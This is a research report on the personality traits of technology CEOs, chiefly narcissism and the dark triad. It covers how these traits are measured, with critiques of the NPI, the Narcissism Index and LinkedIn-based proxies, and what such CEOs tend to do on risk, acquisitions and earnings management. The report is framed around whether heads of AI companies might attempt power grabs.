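# Personality and selection among technology founders and CEOs, and what they imply for power grabs by AI company leaders

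## What do narcissism, the dark triad and risk tolerance mean in this research?

Management researchers have long studied whether chief executives' personalities help to explain what their companies do. They have looked at traits such as narcissism and a taste for risk, usually in connection with acquisitions, spending and profits. A few executives may soon control very powerful AI systems, and this research might help to predict how those executives would use them.

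A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models. In this report, a power grab is an attempt by a person or small group to use advanced AI to gain illegitimate control over a state or society.

*What is malevolence?*, an essay on harmful personality traits by writers on long-term risk, argues that people with such traits are common enough, and likely enough to gain power, to affect how advanced AI turns out. Judging that claim requires knowing what the traits are and how well anyone can measure them.

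### Companies as reflections of their top managers

Much of the field rests on upper echelons theory. Hambrick and Mason (1984), in *Upper Echelons*, proposed that top managers' backgrounds partly predict a company's strategic choices and performance. Bekos and Chari (2026), in the review *Upper Echelons Theory*, trace the idea to bounded rationality, the theory that people decide with limited information and attention. Executives notice only some of what happens in a market and interpret it through their own experience and values, so two executives with the same facts in front of them can take their companies in different directions.

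Hambrick and Mason wrote about background characteristics. An encyclopedia chapter, also titled *Upper Echelons Theory*, gives a longer list of influences on an executive's view, including personality. Personality is harder to study, because career histories are usually on the public record and traits are not. The theory also covers only strategy and performance. An executive's character might show clearly in the acquisitions she makes and still be a poor guide to whether she would try to take over a state, so that link needs separate evidence.

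### What a correlation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 means

When a trait "partly predicts" an outcome, researchers usually measure how strongly with a correlation, written *r*, which runs from −1 to 1. At 0, knowing a person's score on the trait doesn't help predict the outcome (at least along a straight line), and at 1 it predicts the outcome exactly. Correlations between personality traits and behaviour seldom exceed 0.4.

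Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, recommend a simple way to convert a correlation into a number of people. Suppose 100 chief executives score high on a trait, another 100 score low, and half of the 200 make a large acquisition. The number of acquirers among the high scorers is then 50 plus 50 times the correlation between the trait and making an acquisition.

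| Correlation | Acquirers among 100 high scorers | Acquirers among 100 low scorers | A familiar relation of similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | Taking antihistamines and relief from a runny nose (0.11) |
| 0.2 | 60 | 40 | The average published finding in personality psychology (0.21) |
| 0.4 | 70 | 30 | Height and weight among American adults (0.44) |

At a correlation of 0.2, someone who used the trait alone to guess whether a person would commit the act would be right 60 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. This assumes that half of people commit the act. Power grabs are much rarer than that, so they need a different calculation.

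Many papers square the correlation and report the result as "variance explained", so a correlation of 0.3 becomes only 9%. Funder and Ozer think this is misleading. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps each coin that lands heads. The nickel's correlation with the winnings is 0.447 and the dime's is 0.894, which is double, matching the coins' values. Squaring the correlations gives 20% and 80%, which wrongly suggests that a dime is worth four times as much as a nickel.

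Funder and Ozer also distinguish single events from long runs. A correlation of 0.1 hardly matters for one decision, but its effect can add up over hundreds of them. This makes small correlations less useful for the question about AI, since a chief executive's ordinary conduct is a long run and a power grab is a single event. Primbs and colleagues (2022) warn against relying too much on accumulation, which they fear could become a blanket excuse for calling every small effect important. Funder and Ozer also think correlations of 0.4 or more in psychology are probably gross overestimates that large samples and replications rarely confirm.

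### Four dark traits, held in degrees

Grandiose narcissism combines an inflated self-view, a sense of entitlement and a need for admiration. The review *Can neuroscience help to understand narcissism?* puts self-importance and entitlement at the centre of the trait and adds outgoing, socially dominant behaviour. Psychologists also describe a vulnerable form, with low self-esteem and a tendency to envy, which matters less here. Machiavellianism is a tendency to see other people as fit for exploitation and to manipulate them strategically for one's own goals. Psychopathy combines callousness, boldness and impulsiveness. These three traits make up the dark triad. Adding sadism, the tendency to enjoy causing or watching suffering, makes it the dark tetrad.

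The traits can produce the same behaviour for different reasons. A narcissistic manager, for example, might humiliate a subordinate in a meeting because the subordinate had outshone him, and a Machiavellian one because the subordinate was a rival's ally. A manager high in psychopathy might lose his temper and feel no remorse afterwards, and a sadistic one would enjoy the subordinate's humiliation. Braun (2017) observes in *Leader Narcissism and Outcomes in Organizations* that narcissists may not intend any harm. As long as they get the affirmation they need, they do not notice how other people are faring.

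Everyone has these traits to some degree, and a high score is not an illness. But narcissistic personality disorder is a diagnosis, which clinicians make when a patient meets at least five of the nine criteria in the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders. Estimates of how many people have it depend heavily on how many of the symptoms must cause problems. *What is malevolence?* cites a survey of 43,093 American adults. If at least one symptom has to cause trouble in social or working life, 6.2% have the disorder. If every symptom counted towards the diagnosis has to cause distress or impairment, 1.0% do.

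That requirement matters particularly for executives, because a person whose grandiosity has brought wealth and a large staff may not be distressed by it, and so may not be diagnosed, however strong the trait. The essay considers such people more worrying than those the trait impairs. It considers psychopathy somewhat less worrying, because the trait's impulsive and antisocial side should make it harder to win and keep power.

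### The dark core

People who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others. Several psychologists explain this with a single underlying disposition, called the dark factor or D. People high in D tend to pursue their own gain while ignoring, accepting or even seeking harm to others, and they hold beliefs that justify doing so. The psychologists model D on the *g* factor in intelligence research, which explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on the rest. Writers on long-term risk use "malevolence" to mean roughly a very high level of D.

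Some dark traits contain more of the common core than others. Horsten, Moshagen and Hilbig (2023), in *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes to approximate the common core*, gave questionnaires on 16 dark traits to 1,676 members of a German online panel. They estimated the common core from all 16 traits and then from each of 63,002 smaller combinations, to see which came closest to the full version. The dark triad did slightly worse than a typical set of three traits (a correlation of 0.85 with the full core, against a median of 0.86), and the dark tetrad did clearly worse than a typical set of four (0.85 against 0.90). This was probably because of the admiration-seeking side of narcissism, which they measured with items such as "I insist on getting the respect I deserve". Results improved a little when they used a scale that also covers rivalry, with items such as "I want my rivals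 to fail". Machiavellianism, by comparison, consists almost entirely of the core.

This is a problem for research on chief executives, much of which measures narcissism. A wish for admiration is among the weakest indicators of a readiness to harm others, and a high narcissism score may reflect little more than that wish. Narcissism is closer to the dark core in one respect, its self-justifying beliefs, which the University of Copenhagen's *Psychologists define 'the dark core of personality'* describes as very strong. Someone high in narcissism can sincerely believe that he alone will save the world, as *What is malevolence?* puts it in an imagined inner monologue, and that he is justified in crushing anyone who disagrees.

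Not everyone accepts the scheme. Miller, Vize and colleagues (2019), in *A critical appraisal of the Dark Triad literature*, object that current questionnaires barely distinguish Machiavellianism from psychopathy, and that researchers rely too much on convenient samples and a single method of measurement. Sadism is also hard to distinguish from psychopathy. In one study described in the review *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, a model with a single factor for both fitted the data about as well as a model with two. According to *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality*, other psychologists see no need for a new factor and attribute the common core to low honesty-humility or low agreeableness, traits that general personality models already contain. For judging a leader, these disputes are mostly about labels, but they do mean that a finding about "psychopathy" or "Machiavellianism"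 may be about both.

### One decision, five explanations

Narcissism is easy to confuse with several other things common at the top of companies. Suppose a chief executive commits most of the company's cash to a data centre far larger than current customers need, over the finance director's objections.

An overconfident executive would pursue this plan because he overestimates his own ability or the company's prospects, and he would drop it if he came to believe a sober forecast. An executive with high risk tolerance may already believe that forecast. He accepts that the project has, say, a one in three chance of success, and he goes ahead because the possible gain is large enough for him. An ambitious executive wants to achieve and advance, which here means making the company the leader in its industry, and he would gladly do that more cheaply by renting the capacity. Renting would not satisfy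 an executive who wishes to dominate, because he wants customers and rivals to depend on something he controls. A narcissistic executive wants to have the largest data centre in the world and to be admired for it, and he takes the finance director's objection as an insult.

All five look the same from outside. They differ in how the executive would react to a better forecast, a cheaper alternative or a plan that gave someone else the credit, and outsiders seldom see those reactions. One person can also have several of these traits, and psychologists already include socially dominant behaviour in their descriptions of grandiose narcissism. Still, the differences matter a good deal for power grabs. A wish to dominate gives someone a reason to want a coup, and a sense of entitlement may make the result feel deserved. Overconfidence gives no such reason, though it might lead someone to misjudge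 the chances of success.

### The Narcissistic Personality Inventory

The standard questionnaire for narcissism is the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI). Its usual version has 40 pairs of statements, and respondents pick the statement in each pair that fits them better. In an example from *When does narcissism matter?*, a recent study of college students, respondents get a point for choosing "I see myself as a good leader" over "I am not sure if I would make a good leader." Total scores range from 0 to 40. The items cover seven attributes: authority, exhibitionism, superiority, entitlement, exploitativeness, self-sufficiency and vanity.

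Some of these items measure narcissism poorly in executives. A competent chief executive ought to see herself as a good leader, but she gets a point for narcissism when she says so. *Gender differences in brain structure and resting-state functional connectivity*, which used the NPI, lists "I will be a success" as an authority item and "I want to amount to something in the eyes of the world" as an entitlement item. Ambition alone would be enough reason to agree with either.

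For this reason some researchers prefer to score the NPI in three parts: leadership and authority, grandiose exhibitionism, and entitlement and exploitativeness. The last part matters most for questions about abuse of power. In early research that Braun cites, it was the only part that correlated significantly with two measures of pathological narcissism. But it can also be the least reliable. *Social Media Approval Reduces Emotional Arousal for People High in Narcissism* reports how consistent the answers were within each part, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Leadership and authority scored 0.84, while entitlement and exploitativeness scored only 0.57.

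The NPI measures the overall trait fairly well. Miller and colleagues (2014) compared a range of narcissism questionnaires and found the NPI among the closest matches to expert ratings of grandiose narcissism. It works less well as a substitute for a diagnosis of narcissistic personality disorder. Its designers drew on the clinical criteria of the day but meant it for the general population. *Validation of self-report measures of narcissism against a diagnostic interview* (Baggio, Iglesias and colleagues, 2022) compared a 13-item version with clinical interviews of 123 psychiatric outpatients in Geneva and found a correlation of about 0.5. That would be very high for a trait and a behaviour, but it is low for two measures of supposedly the same thing. Baggio and colleagues wanted at least 0.7 for that. Only 11 of the patients had the disorder, so the estimate is rough.

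People can also answer the NPI about someone else, and who answers matters. Self-reports draw on private knowledge, and several studies suggest that people have at least partial insight into their own dark traits. But a respondent with something to gain can fake the answers, and *What is malevolence?* considers self-report nearly useless for identifying the most dangerous people when the stakes are high. Colleagues have less reason to flatter, though they see conduct and have to guess at motives. Narcissists also often make a charming first impression that wears off, so a colleague's rating may depend on how long they have known the person.

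In a meta-analysis that Braun describes, more narcissistic leaders rated themselves as more effective, but other people rated moderately narcissistic leaders as the most effective.

Few chief executives will fill in a personality questionnaire for a researcher or let their staff do it for them. Many studies therefore infer narcissism from indirect evidence such as photographs and pay, most often with a score called the Narcissism Index.

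## How is a CEO's narcissism measured without a test, and do the measures work?

Junge, Graf-Vlachy and colleagues (2024) observe in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface*, a study of chief executives and their top management teams, that executives may not want to admit to narcissism. This gives them a reason to avoid questionnaires about it. A few research teams have persuaded chief executives to take the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) anyway, but those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

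Instead of a test, researchers use indirect scores called unobtrusive measures. These scores have to be reliable, meaning they come out consistently, and valid, meaning they measure what they are meant to measure. Counting the letters in a CEO's surname, for example, would give a reliable score but not a valid measure of narcissism.

### Scoring one chief executive with the Narcissism Index

Chatterjee and Hambrick introduced the Narcissism Index in *It's all about me* (2007), which linked high scores to bold decisions that attract attention. They asked how each theme of the Narcissistic Personality Inventory (NPI) might show up in a company's documents. For example, someone who likes to look at himself in the mirror might enjoy the visibility of being chief executive.

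The first part of the index is the executive's photograph in the annual report. The score is four if he appears alone on more than half a page, three if he appears alone but smaller, two if he appears with colleagues and one if there is no photograph. The second part is how often the company's press releases name him, since a narcissist is expected to push for credit. The third and fourth parts divide his pay by that of the second-highest-paid executive, once for cash and once for shares, options and deferred pay. Someone who thinks he is worth far more than his colleagues should want pay that shows it. Most later versions omit a fifth part, his use of words like "I" and "my" in interviews.

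These parts come in different units, so researchers convert each one to the number of standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) the executive lies above or below the sample average, and then take the mean of these scores. They usually use data from the executive's second and third years in the job, because the succession often distorts first-year figures.

Anna Keller is an invented chief executive of a software company. One of her two annual reports has a full-page portrait of her (four points) and the other has a group photograph (two points), so she averages three. Press releases name her four times per thousand words. She earns $1.2 million in cash and $9 million in shares, while her deputy earns $0.8 million in cash and $3 million in shares. The sample figures below are also invented.

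| Part of the index | Keller | Sample average | Standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph (1 to 4 points) | 3.0 | 2.2 | 0.8 | +1.0 |
| Mentions per 1,000 words of press releases | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 |
| Cash pay relative to deputy | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| Non-cash pay relative to deputy | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.0 | +1.1 |
| **Narcissism Index (mean)** | | | | **+0.6** |

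The average executive scores 0, so Keller looks fairly narcissistic, but her bargaining position and a design choice could account for nearly all of her score. Suppose a competitor had tried to hire her, and the board had given her an extra $3.3 million in shares to make her stay. Without that grant, her non-cash pay would be average for the sample and her score would be 0.3. Suppose also that the portrait was the communications department's idea. If the department had used a group photograph in both reports instead, her score would fall further, to 0.01.

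Pay can also understate narcissism. A founder who owns much of the company may draw almost no salary, and would then get one of the lowest pay scores in the sample however narcissistic he was.

The index's designers anticipated some of this and interviewed consultants on corporate communications and executive pay, who confirmed that chief executives have considerable control over both. They also found that executives who moved between companies kept similar scores, while successive chief executives of one company often had quite different ones. This is good evidence that the index measures something about the individual, but it doesn't show that the trait is narcissism, since a sought-after executive would also take her bargaining power to her next job.

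### Do the parts of the index agree with each other?

If photographs, press releases and pay all reflect one trait, executives who score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Researchers summarise this agreement with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which equals 1 when the parts agree perfectly. The usual minimum for a research measure is about 0.7.

The original sample of 111 chief executives had an alpha of 0.75, but few others have matched it. Of 43 studies that measured the narcissism of 14,956 chief executives from archives, only six reported an alpha that met the minimum. Those six covered 791 executives, about 5% of the total, and some of their other reliability results were poor. The other 37 studies had unacceptable reliability or reported no evidence that their measures were reliable.

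In ten of the studies, alpha was 0.58 or lower and the researchers had not reported it. In another ten, the researchers cited the index to justify their measure but used only one indicator, such as the photograph, so agreement between indicators could not be checked. A careful replication of the original procedure in three new samples of CEOs also failed to reach acceptable reliability.

Low agreement between the parts means that two executives can get the same score for unrelated reasons, one because of a large portrait and the other because of a large stock grant. Each part might capture a different side of narcissism, but showing this would require comparing each part separately with some other measure of the trait.

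### Does the index measure narcissism?

Several research teams have made that comparison, with very different results.

| What researchers compared with the index | People scored | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One rating of narcissism by securities analysts, who had a very short definition | 39 chief executives | 0.82 |
| Ratings by other industry analysts | 16 chief executives | 0.73 |
| A 16-item NPI that psychologists filled in after watching interviews | 24 chief executives | 0.84 |
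| The NPI, answered by the person, in a simulation | 601 members of the public | 0.26 |
| The same, in a shorter simulation | 97 managing directors and chief executives in Germany | 0.15 |

The high correlations all come from outsiders' ratings of small groups of executives. Analysts follow companies closely, so they had probably read many of the same press releases and knew roughly what the executives earned. If a large portrait and very high pay lead an analyst to rate an executive as a narcissist, the rating will agree with the index whether or not it is correct.

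The simulations avoided this problem. In them, 601 people recruited online each played the head of one of America's 500 largest companies for three simulated years. They picked a photograph for the annual report, set their own pay and their deputy's, and chose passages for press releases, some of which quoted the chief executive. Afterwards they took the NPI. The index correlated with their NPI scores at 0.26, far below the 0.7 that Baggio and colleagues wanted for two measures of the same trait. It also correlated at 0.17 with psychopathy and 0.15 with Machiavellianism, so it barely distinguished narcissism from the rest of the dark triad. The photograph alone correlated with the NPI at 0.19 among the online participants and at −0.06 among the German directors.

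The simulation is limited evidence because nobody received the money they awarded themselves and few of the German directors ran large companies. With only 97 people, the true correlation in that group could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to 0.34. The index might work better on real decisions by the heads of big American companies, but the case for it would then rest on the small analyst and interview studies.

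The simulations also varied the company's results, and this changed people's scores. The online participants scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher after a good year than after a bad one. The German directors scored lower after a good year, perhaps because experienced managers, or Germans, think it wiser to share the credit for success. So when a study links the index to company performance, the performance may be influencing the score.

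### Saying "I"

The pronoun measure goes back to *Narcissism and the use of personal pronouns* (1988), in which 24 men and 24 women talked for about five minutes on any subject they liked and then took the NPI. Those with higher scores tended to use more first-person singular pronouns. It seems natural that self-absorbed people would talk about themselves, and researchers later applied the idea to chief executives' interviews and letters to shareholders. But they were slow to test it on a large sample.

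In *Narcissism and the Use of Personal Pronouns Revisited*, Carey, Brucks and colleagues (2015) repeated the test with 4,811 people at five laboratories, using five narcissism measures, two languages, and tasks that ranged from private writing to public speech. The overall correlation between narcissism and pronoun use was 0.01 after a published correction. They also found no correlation in any single setting or for any type of pronoun.

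*Notes from the Underground*, a paper on how personality relates to self-reference, links frequent use of "I" to neuroticism, partly through rumination. A chief executive who often talks about himself may therefore be worrying rather than boasting.

Some researchers had already dropped pronouns from the index for a different reason. After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 American law on corporate reporting, executives' interviews became more formulaic, and pronoun use stopped correlating with the other indicators. Other studies kept counting pronouns in letters to shareholders, which lawyers and speechwriters also help write.

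### Signatures and LinkedIn profiles

Signature size is simpler to score. Researchers draw a rectangle around the chief executive's signature in the annual report, measure its area and divide by the number of letters in the name. Junge and colleagues cite experiments that support the measure, but its correlation with their own index of narcissism was only 0.21. A big signature may reflect handwriting habits or an outgoing personality, and the report's designer can enlarge a scanned signature to fill a space.

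Junge and colleagues based their own index on LinkedIn profiles, because annual reports contain little about anyone below the chief executive. The index combines five counts: pictures of the executive, words in the "About" section, and the numbers of jobs, skills and credentials listed. They looked for 14,115 executives at large American companies and found profiles for 11,705. The five counts tended to rise and fall together, with an alpha of 0.80. For 147 chief executives, the LinkedIn index correlated at 0.54 with the original Narcissism Index and at 0.62 with the version without pronouns.

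They also responded to the objection that communications staff may write the profiles. They argue that staff would only write what the executive would approve, and that the profiles don't look like company products anyway. Out of 50 profiles chosen at random, only four had pictures showing the company's name, slogan or products. Fewer than a fifth of the "About" sections mentioned the company, and profiles from the same company varied a lot. This makes it unlikely that communications staff run most of these profiles, but it doesn't answer the objection for annual reports, which a company's staff certainly produce.

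The five LinkedIn counts could also agree for reasons that have little to do with narcissism, because someone who fills in his profile thoroughly will score high on all of them, whether he is vain, conscientious or looking for a job. Junge and colleagues gave executives without profiles, about one in six, a zero on every count and treated them as low in narcissism, which makes the counts agree more closely than they otherwise would. The LinkedIn index also correlated more strongly with extraversion (0.29), which a machine-learning tool estimated from the executives' speech on conference calls, than with signature size (0.21).

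All these comparisons test one indirect measure against another. emlyon's *Is my boss a narcissist?*, a sympathetic survey of the field from a French business school, claims that the LinkedIn index also correlates strongly with traditional tests such as the NPI, but the validation in *Narcissism at the CEO–TMT Interface* did not use the NPI. The proxies may well agree because they all measure how prominently an executive presents himself. That is close to the admiration-seeking side of narcissism, which Horsten and colleagues found to be a weak indicator of readiness to harm others.

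### Ratings by people, and by machines

Researchers can also use the video method, in which trained raters watch clips of a chief executive and answer the NPI about him. The raters tend to agree with each other. The two psychologists who watched 76 interviews with the 24 chief executives in the table above reached an agreement of 0.78. But raters may agree because they are all responding to the same charm, confidence or media training. The two psychologists' ratings correlated with the Narcissism Index at 0.84, but in another project video ratings correlated with it at only 0.40. At least one of the two methods must be failing to measure a good deal of the trait.

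Written records can give raters more evidence. Raters read long biographical files, which included direct quotations, on 75 heads of Major League Baseball organisations. Such files can cover years of behaviour, including how someone treated rivals or took criticism, but journalists and biographers chose which episodes to record.

Some researchers have asked current employees to rate their chief executive, and company directors have answered questions about chief executives' personalities in a Stanford survey. Employees can observe whether their boss takes credit for their work or punishes disagreement, which no photograph reveals. But they also have loyalties and grudges, and may remember a successful boss as more confident and a failed one as more arrogant. Directors usually see the executive at his most careful, and many of them helped to hire him. Even so, ratings from several people who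 answer independently are probably the best substitute for a test, because these people have seen the behaviour that narcissism is supposed to produce.

Software can rate large numbers of executives more cheaply than people can. Junge and colleagues scored extraversion and neuroticism with a tool trained on existing examples, and a large language model could score narcissism from interviews or earnings calls in much the same way. To test whether such scores are valid, researchers should compare them with questionnaires or with the judgments of people who know the executives. Agreement with human readers would not be enough. Carey and colleagues note that people strongly perceive frequent use of "I" as a sign of narcissism, although the link does not exist, and a model that imitated those people would repeat their mistake.

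Some features of language do correlate with narcissism. Holtzman, Tackman and colleagues analysed texts from 4,941 people in 15 samples for *Linguistic Markers of Grandiose Narcissism*. The strongest positive markers were words about sport, second-person pronouns and swear words. These would be hard to use on chief executives, because they seldom swear on earnings calls and may talk about sport because their company sells sportswear.

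### Different measures, different findings

If the measures all captured the same trait, studies should reach similar conclusions whichever one they used. In *Making CEO Narcissism Research Great*, Cragun, Olsen and Wright (2019) combined a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) with a literature review. They identified five methods of measuring narcissism in chief executives and found mixed results that might depend on the method. More than half of the articles they reviewed used the Narcissism Index or a variant of it.

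A larger meta-analysis by Honsová and colleagues pooled 124 studies from 2007 to 2025 and found that the results depended strongly on the measure. Narcissism often had a weak or even negative link to company performance when chief executives described themselves, while ratings by other people suggested a small positive link. Unobtrusive measures such as the Narcissism Index and signature size gave inconsistent results, and Honsová and colleagues suspect that these measures may reflect something other than narcissism.

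The positive link in other people's ratings might be real. But raters often know how the company is doing, and a bold, self-assured manner is easier to notice in a CEO whose company has just had a record year. Self-reports have a different weakness, since the CEOs who volunteer for a personality test are unlikely to be typical.

In *Is a Narcissistic Boss an Asset or a Liability for a Company*, from the Prague University of Economics and Business, researcher Kubíček concludes that the data cannot settle whether narcissistic leaders help or harm company performance. Honsová adds that the findings may conflict because researchers lack a way to measure narcissism that is both practical and reliable, rather than because its effects differ between companies.

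### Can large samples make up for a poor measure?

Defenders of unobtrusive measures reasonably reply that nobody will get thousands of executives to take the NPI, whereas Junge and colleagues could analyse 12,791 executives at 1,582 companies. They can also argue that noise in a measure usually weakens an observed correlation rather than creating one. Suppose narcissism correlates at 0.30 with making acquisitions, and the index correlates at 0.26 with narcissism. If the rest of the index is pure noise, researchers will observe a correlation of only 0.30 times 0.26, or about 0.08. On this view, any correlation they find probably understates the real one.

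The argument works when the errors are unrelated to the outcome. Keller's stock grant shows how the two can be related. If boards give such grants mainly to executives they expect to expand the company, the grants will raise index scores at the companies that go on to make acquisitions. The index will then predict acquisitions even if narcissism has no effect on them. Company size and recent results can cause the same problem, and a larger sample only makes the false result look more certain.

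The size of a finding can be a sign that this has happened. Correlations between traits and behaviour usually reach about 0.4 at most. If the index correlates with narcissism at 0.26, a true correlation of 0.4 between narcissism and some decision should show up as only about 0.10. A correlation of 0.2 between the index and the decision would imply a true correlation of nearly 0.8, which is hard to believe. Either the index is much better than the simulations suggest, or something besides narcissism accounts for part of the result.

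Noise can also exaggerate findings when samples are small and journals prefer positive results. With 111 executives, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.08, the estimate would reach that threshold only when chance had more than doubled it, and those inflated estimates are the most likely to be published.

Calculating the Narcissism Index for the head of an AI company would reveal very little about how narcissistic that person is. Errors in individual executives' scores can cancel out across a large sample, but they remain in any one executive's score. If scores on the index and the NPI both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.26, about 58 of every 100 people in the upper half on the index will also be in the upper half on the NPI, compared with 50 by chance. (Funder and Ozer's conversion would give 63, but cutting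 continuous scores into halves loses some information.) At 0.15, the correlation among the German directors, the figure is about 55.

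## What do narcissistic CEOs do differently?

Researchers can still test whether CEOs who score high on the Narcissism Index run their companies differently as a group. Most of this research covers strategy, risk and legal trouble.

### Bigger bets, similar averages

Chatterjee and Hambrick built the index to study 111 chief executives of computer hardware and software companies between 1992 and 2004. In *It's all about me*, they found that companies with more narcissistic chief executives made more and larger acquisitions and shifted more of their resources between uses. These companies' results were also more extreme and fluctuated more, but they generally performed no better or worse than the others.

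Narcissistic CEOs' companies had returns that varied more from year to year, but their average returns were similar to other companies'. They were more like a company that earns 25% one year and loses 15% the next than one that earns 5% every year, though both average 5%. In *New study measures narcissistic CEOs' effect on corporate strategy, performance* (2007), a press release from Penn State, Chatterjee and Hambrick explained that narcissists "gravitate to bold and highly visible choices". Buying a competitor, for example, is more likely to make the news than gradually improving an existing product.

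Later research on performance is divided. Tayan's *Are Narcissistic CEOs All That Bad?* introduces results from the Stanford survey of company directors, and Board Agenda, a publication for directors, reports that median share-price performance was lower at companies with narcissistic chief executives. The median could be lower even if the averages are equal, because a few huge successes can raise an average without moving the median. Charles O'Reilly, one of the Stanford researchers, makes a similar point in Savchuk's *Narcissistic CEOs Weaken Collaboration and Integrity* (2019): "We see the 10% of narcissists that succeeded and call them visionaries." He says the other 90% "flamed out", but such a high failure rate is hard to reconcile with the ordinary average results that Chatterjee and Hambrick found.

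Haar and de Jong (2023), in *Is the dark triad always detrimental to firm performance?*, studied the whole dark triad, not just narcissism, at 840 companies in New Zealand. Companies whose chief executives scored high on it did better on breakthrough sales but worse on overall organisational performance. They suggest this is because outsiders see such a leader from a distance, while the company's managers have to work with him. The harm was smaller in highly competitive markets.

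Stock analysts seem wary of narcissistic CEOs. Turner, Adigüzel and Sidhu (2023), in *CEO Narcissism, Corporate Inertia, and Securities Analysts' Stock Recommendations*, studied companies in the S&P 100, an index of very large American firms, and found that analysts gave less favourable recommendations when the chief executive was more narcissistic. This tendency was stronger at larger companies and did not depend on the company's age, although the researchers had predicted that it would be weaker at old, large companies that needed change. It was weaker at companies with good reputations.

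### Risk in banks and boardrooms

Studies of narcissistic chief executives have mixed results on performance but tend to find that they take more risks. Buyl, Boone and Wade (2019), in *CEO narcissism, risk-taking, and resilience*, followed 92 chief executives of American commercial banks from 2006 to 2014. Before the banking collapse of September 2008, banks with more narcissistic chief executives had riskier policies, including investing more in derivatives and mortgage-backed securities.

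This effect was larger when the chief executive held stock options, which pay off if the share price rises but cost the holder nothing extra if it collapses. It was smaller when the board included outside directors with relevant knowledge. So how much risk the trait produces seems to depend on the chief executive's pay and the board's oversight.

After the collapse, banks led by narcissistic CEOs took longer than other banks to return to their earlier performance, partly because of the risks they had taken. Government rescue money reduced the difference. Tilburg University, where Buyl works, concluded that the rescue had in effect financed the narcissistic CEOs' high-risk strategies.

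Patel and Cooper, who also studied the crisis, reached a different conclusion about recovery. *See You in Court* (O'Reilly, Doerr and Chatman, 2018) reports that they found companies with narcissistic chief executives suffered more during the crisis but performed better afterwards. In both studies, these companies were more exposed when the crisis hit.

A chief executive usually needs the board's approval for very large risks. In *Setting the tone to get their way*, Tuggle, Borgholthaus and colleagues (2024) used transcripts of board meetings, which companies seldom share, to study how narcissistic chief executives get that approval. The transcripts covered 197 chief executives at 88 public American companies between 1994 and 2015. They scored narcissism with a version of the Narcissism Index and used text-analysis software to rate how positively each board discussed risk.

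Boards with a more narcissistic chief executive discussed risk more positively, especially if he also chaired the board. Companies whose boards talked this way then spent more on risky strategies. The Strategic Management Society, whose journal published the study, describes several ways a chief executive could encourage such talk. He can fill the board with friendly directors over time and present his plans with infectious enthusiasm. As chair, he can also decide who speaks, invite outside experts who agree with him, or hold a winter meeting somewhere tropical.

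This evidence is closer to the actual decisions than most, but it has gaps. *How narcissistic CEOs steer boardroom conversations toward risk-taking* (Dolan, 2024) reports that the 88 companies came from a pool of more than 1,900, so the sample covers less than 5% of them. *Study shows how narcissistic CEOs influence boards of directors* (2024) explains that the researchers had to ask companies for the transcripts. Companies that agreed may have unusual boards. The software could rate the tone of a discussion but not its quality, so its ratings can't show whether directors were enthusiastic because the chief executive had manipulated them or because his plan was good.

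Other research suggests that narcissists pay less attention to what their directors know. In a study of 300 large American companies between 1997 and 2006, which its researchers describe in INSEAD Knowledge, narcissistic chief executives tended to copy strategies from companies where they had worked. Strategies that their directors had seen at other companies influenced them less, and the most narcissistic sometimes did the opposite of what their directors had seen. Narcissists may also discount their own track record. Chatterjee and Hambrick (2011) studied "capability cues", the signs executives use to judge their own ability. Good cues normally make executives bolder and bad ones more timid, but O'Reilly and colleagues cite this work as evidence that narcissists play down objective indicators of their performance.

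Haar and de Jong report that a meta-analysis by Wang and colleagues (2016) found a correlation of 0.18 between a CEO's "grandiose self-concept" and the company's risk-taking. This is the best single figure for the link between narcissism and risk. It is a corrected figure, which normally means the researchers raised it to allow for measurement error. On Funder and Ozer's conversion, 59 of every 100 CEOs with a grandiose self-concept would run a high-risk company, compared with 41 of every 100 without one. Haar and de Jong regard this as one of the stronger effects in research on CEO personality, where most effects are small.

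### Fraud, flattering accounts and lawsuits

Misconduct is harder to study than risk because people try to hide it. In *Narcissus Enters the Courtroom*, Rijsenbilt and Commandeur (2013) scored S&P 500 chief executives from 1992 to 2008 on 15 indicators of narcissism, including only those with more than three years in the job. They identified fraud from accounting enforcement releases by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Fraud was more common under chief executives with higher scores.

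The SEC only publishes releases about cases it has found and decided to pursue, which could distort the result. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 narcissistic chief executives commit fraud, and so do 100 out of 1,000 others. If journalists and investors watch the narcissists more closely, the SEC might catch 30 of them and only 20 of the others. Narcissists would then seem 50% more likely to commit fraud, although the true rates are the same. The study could also understate the link if narcissists are better at charming auditors and the SEC misses more of their frauds.

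Researchers can avoid this problem by looking for signs of manipulation in every company's accounts. In *The Deliberate Engagement of Narcissistic CEOs in Earnings Management*, Buchholz, Lopatta and Maas (2019) did this for 1,126 chief executives at 671 companies in the S&P 500 between 1992 and 2012. They examined accruals, the difference between the earnings a company reports and the cash it receives. For example, a company that delivers goods in December and expects payment in March has to estimate how many customers will never pay. A low estimate raises this year's profit, and a high one defers some profit to later years.

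Some accruals are unavoidable, so researchers estimate how much of the total reflects management's discretion. Buchholz and colleagues found larger discretionary accruals under highly narcissistic chief executives, both those that raise reported profits and those that lower them. They conclude that these executives inflate profits in some years and hold them back in others to report better results later.

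This method doesn't depend on anyone being caught, but it can wrongly suggest manipulation when a company's business is just unusual. Acquisitions complicate a company's accounts, and Buchholz and colleagues used the number of acquisitions as one of their 15 indicators of narcissism. A chief executive who bought many companies could therefore have a high narcissism score and odd-looking accruals without manipulating anything. Earnings management is also often lawful, though Buchholz and colleagues consider it unethical when executives do it for personal advantage.

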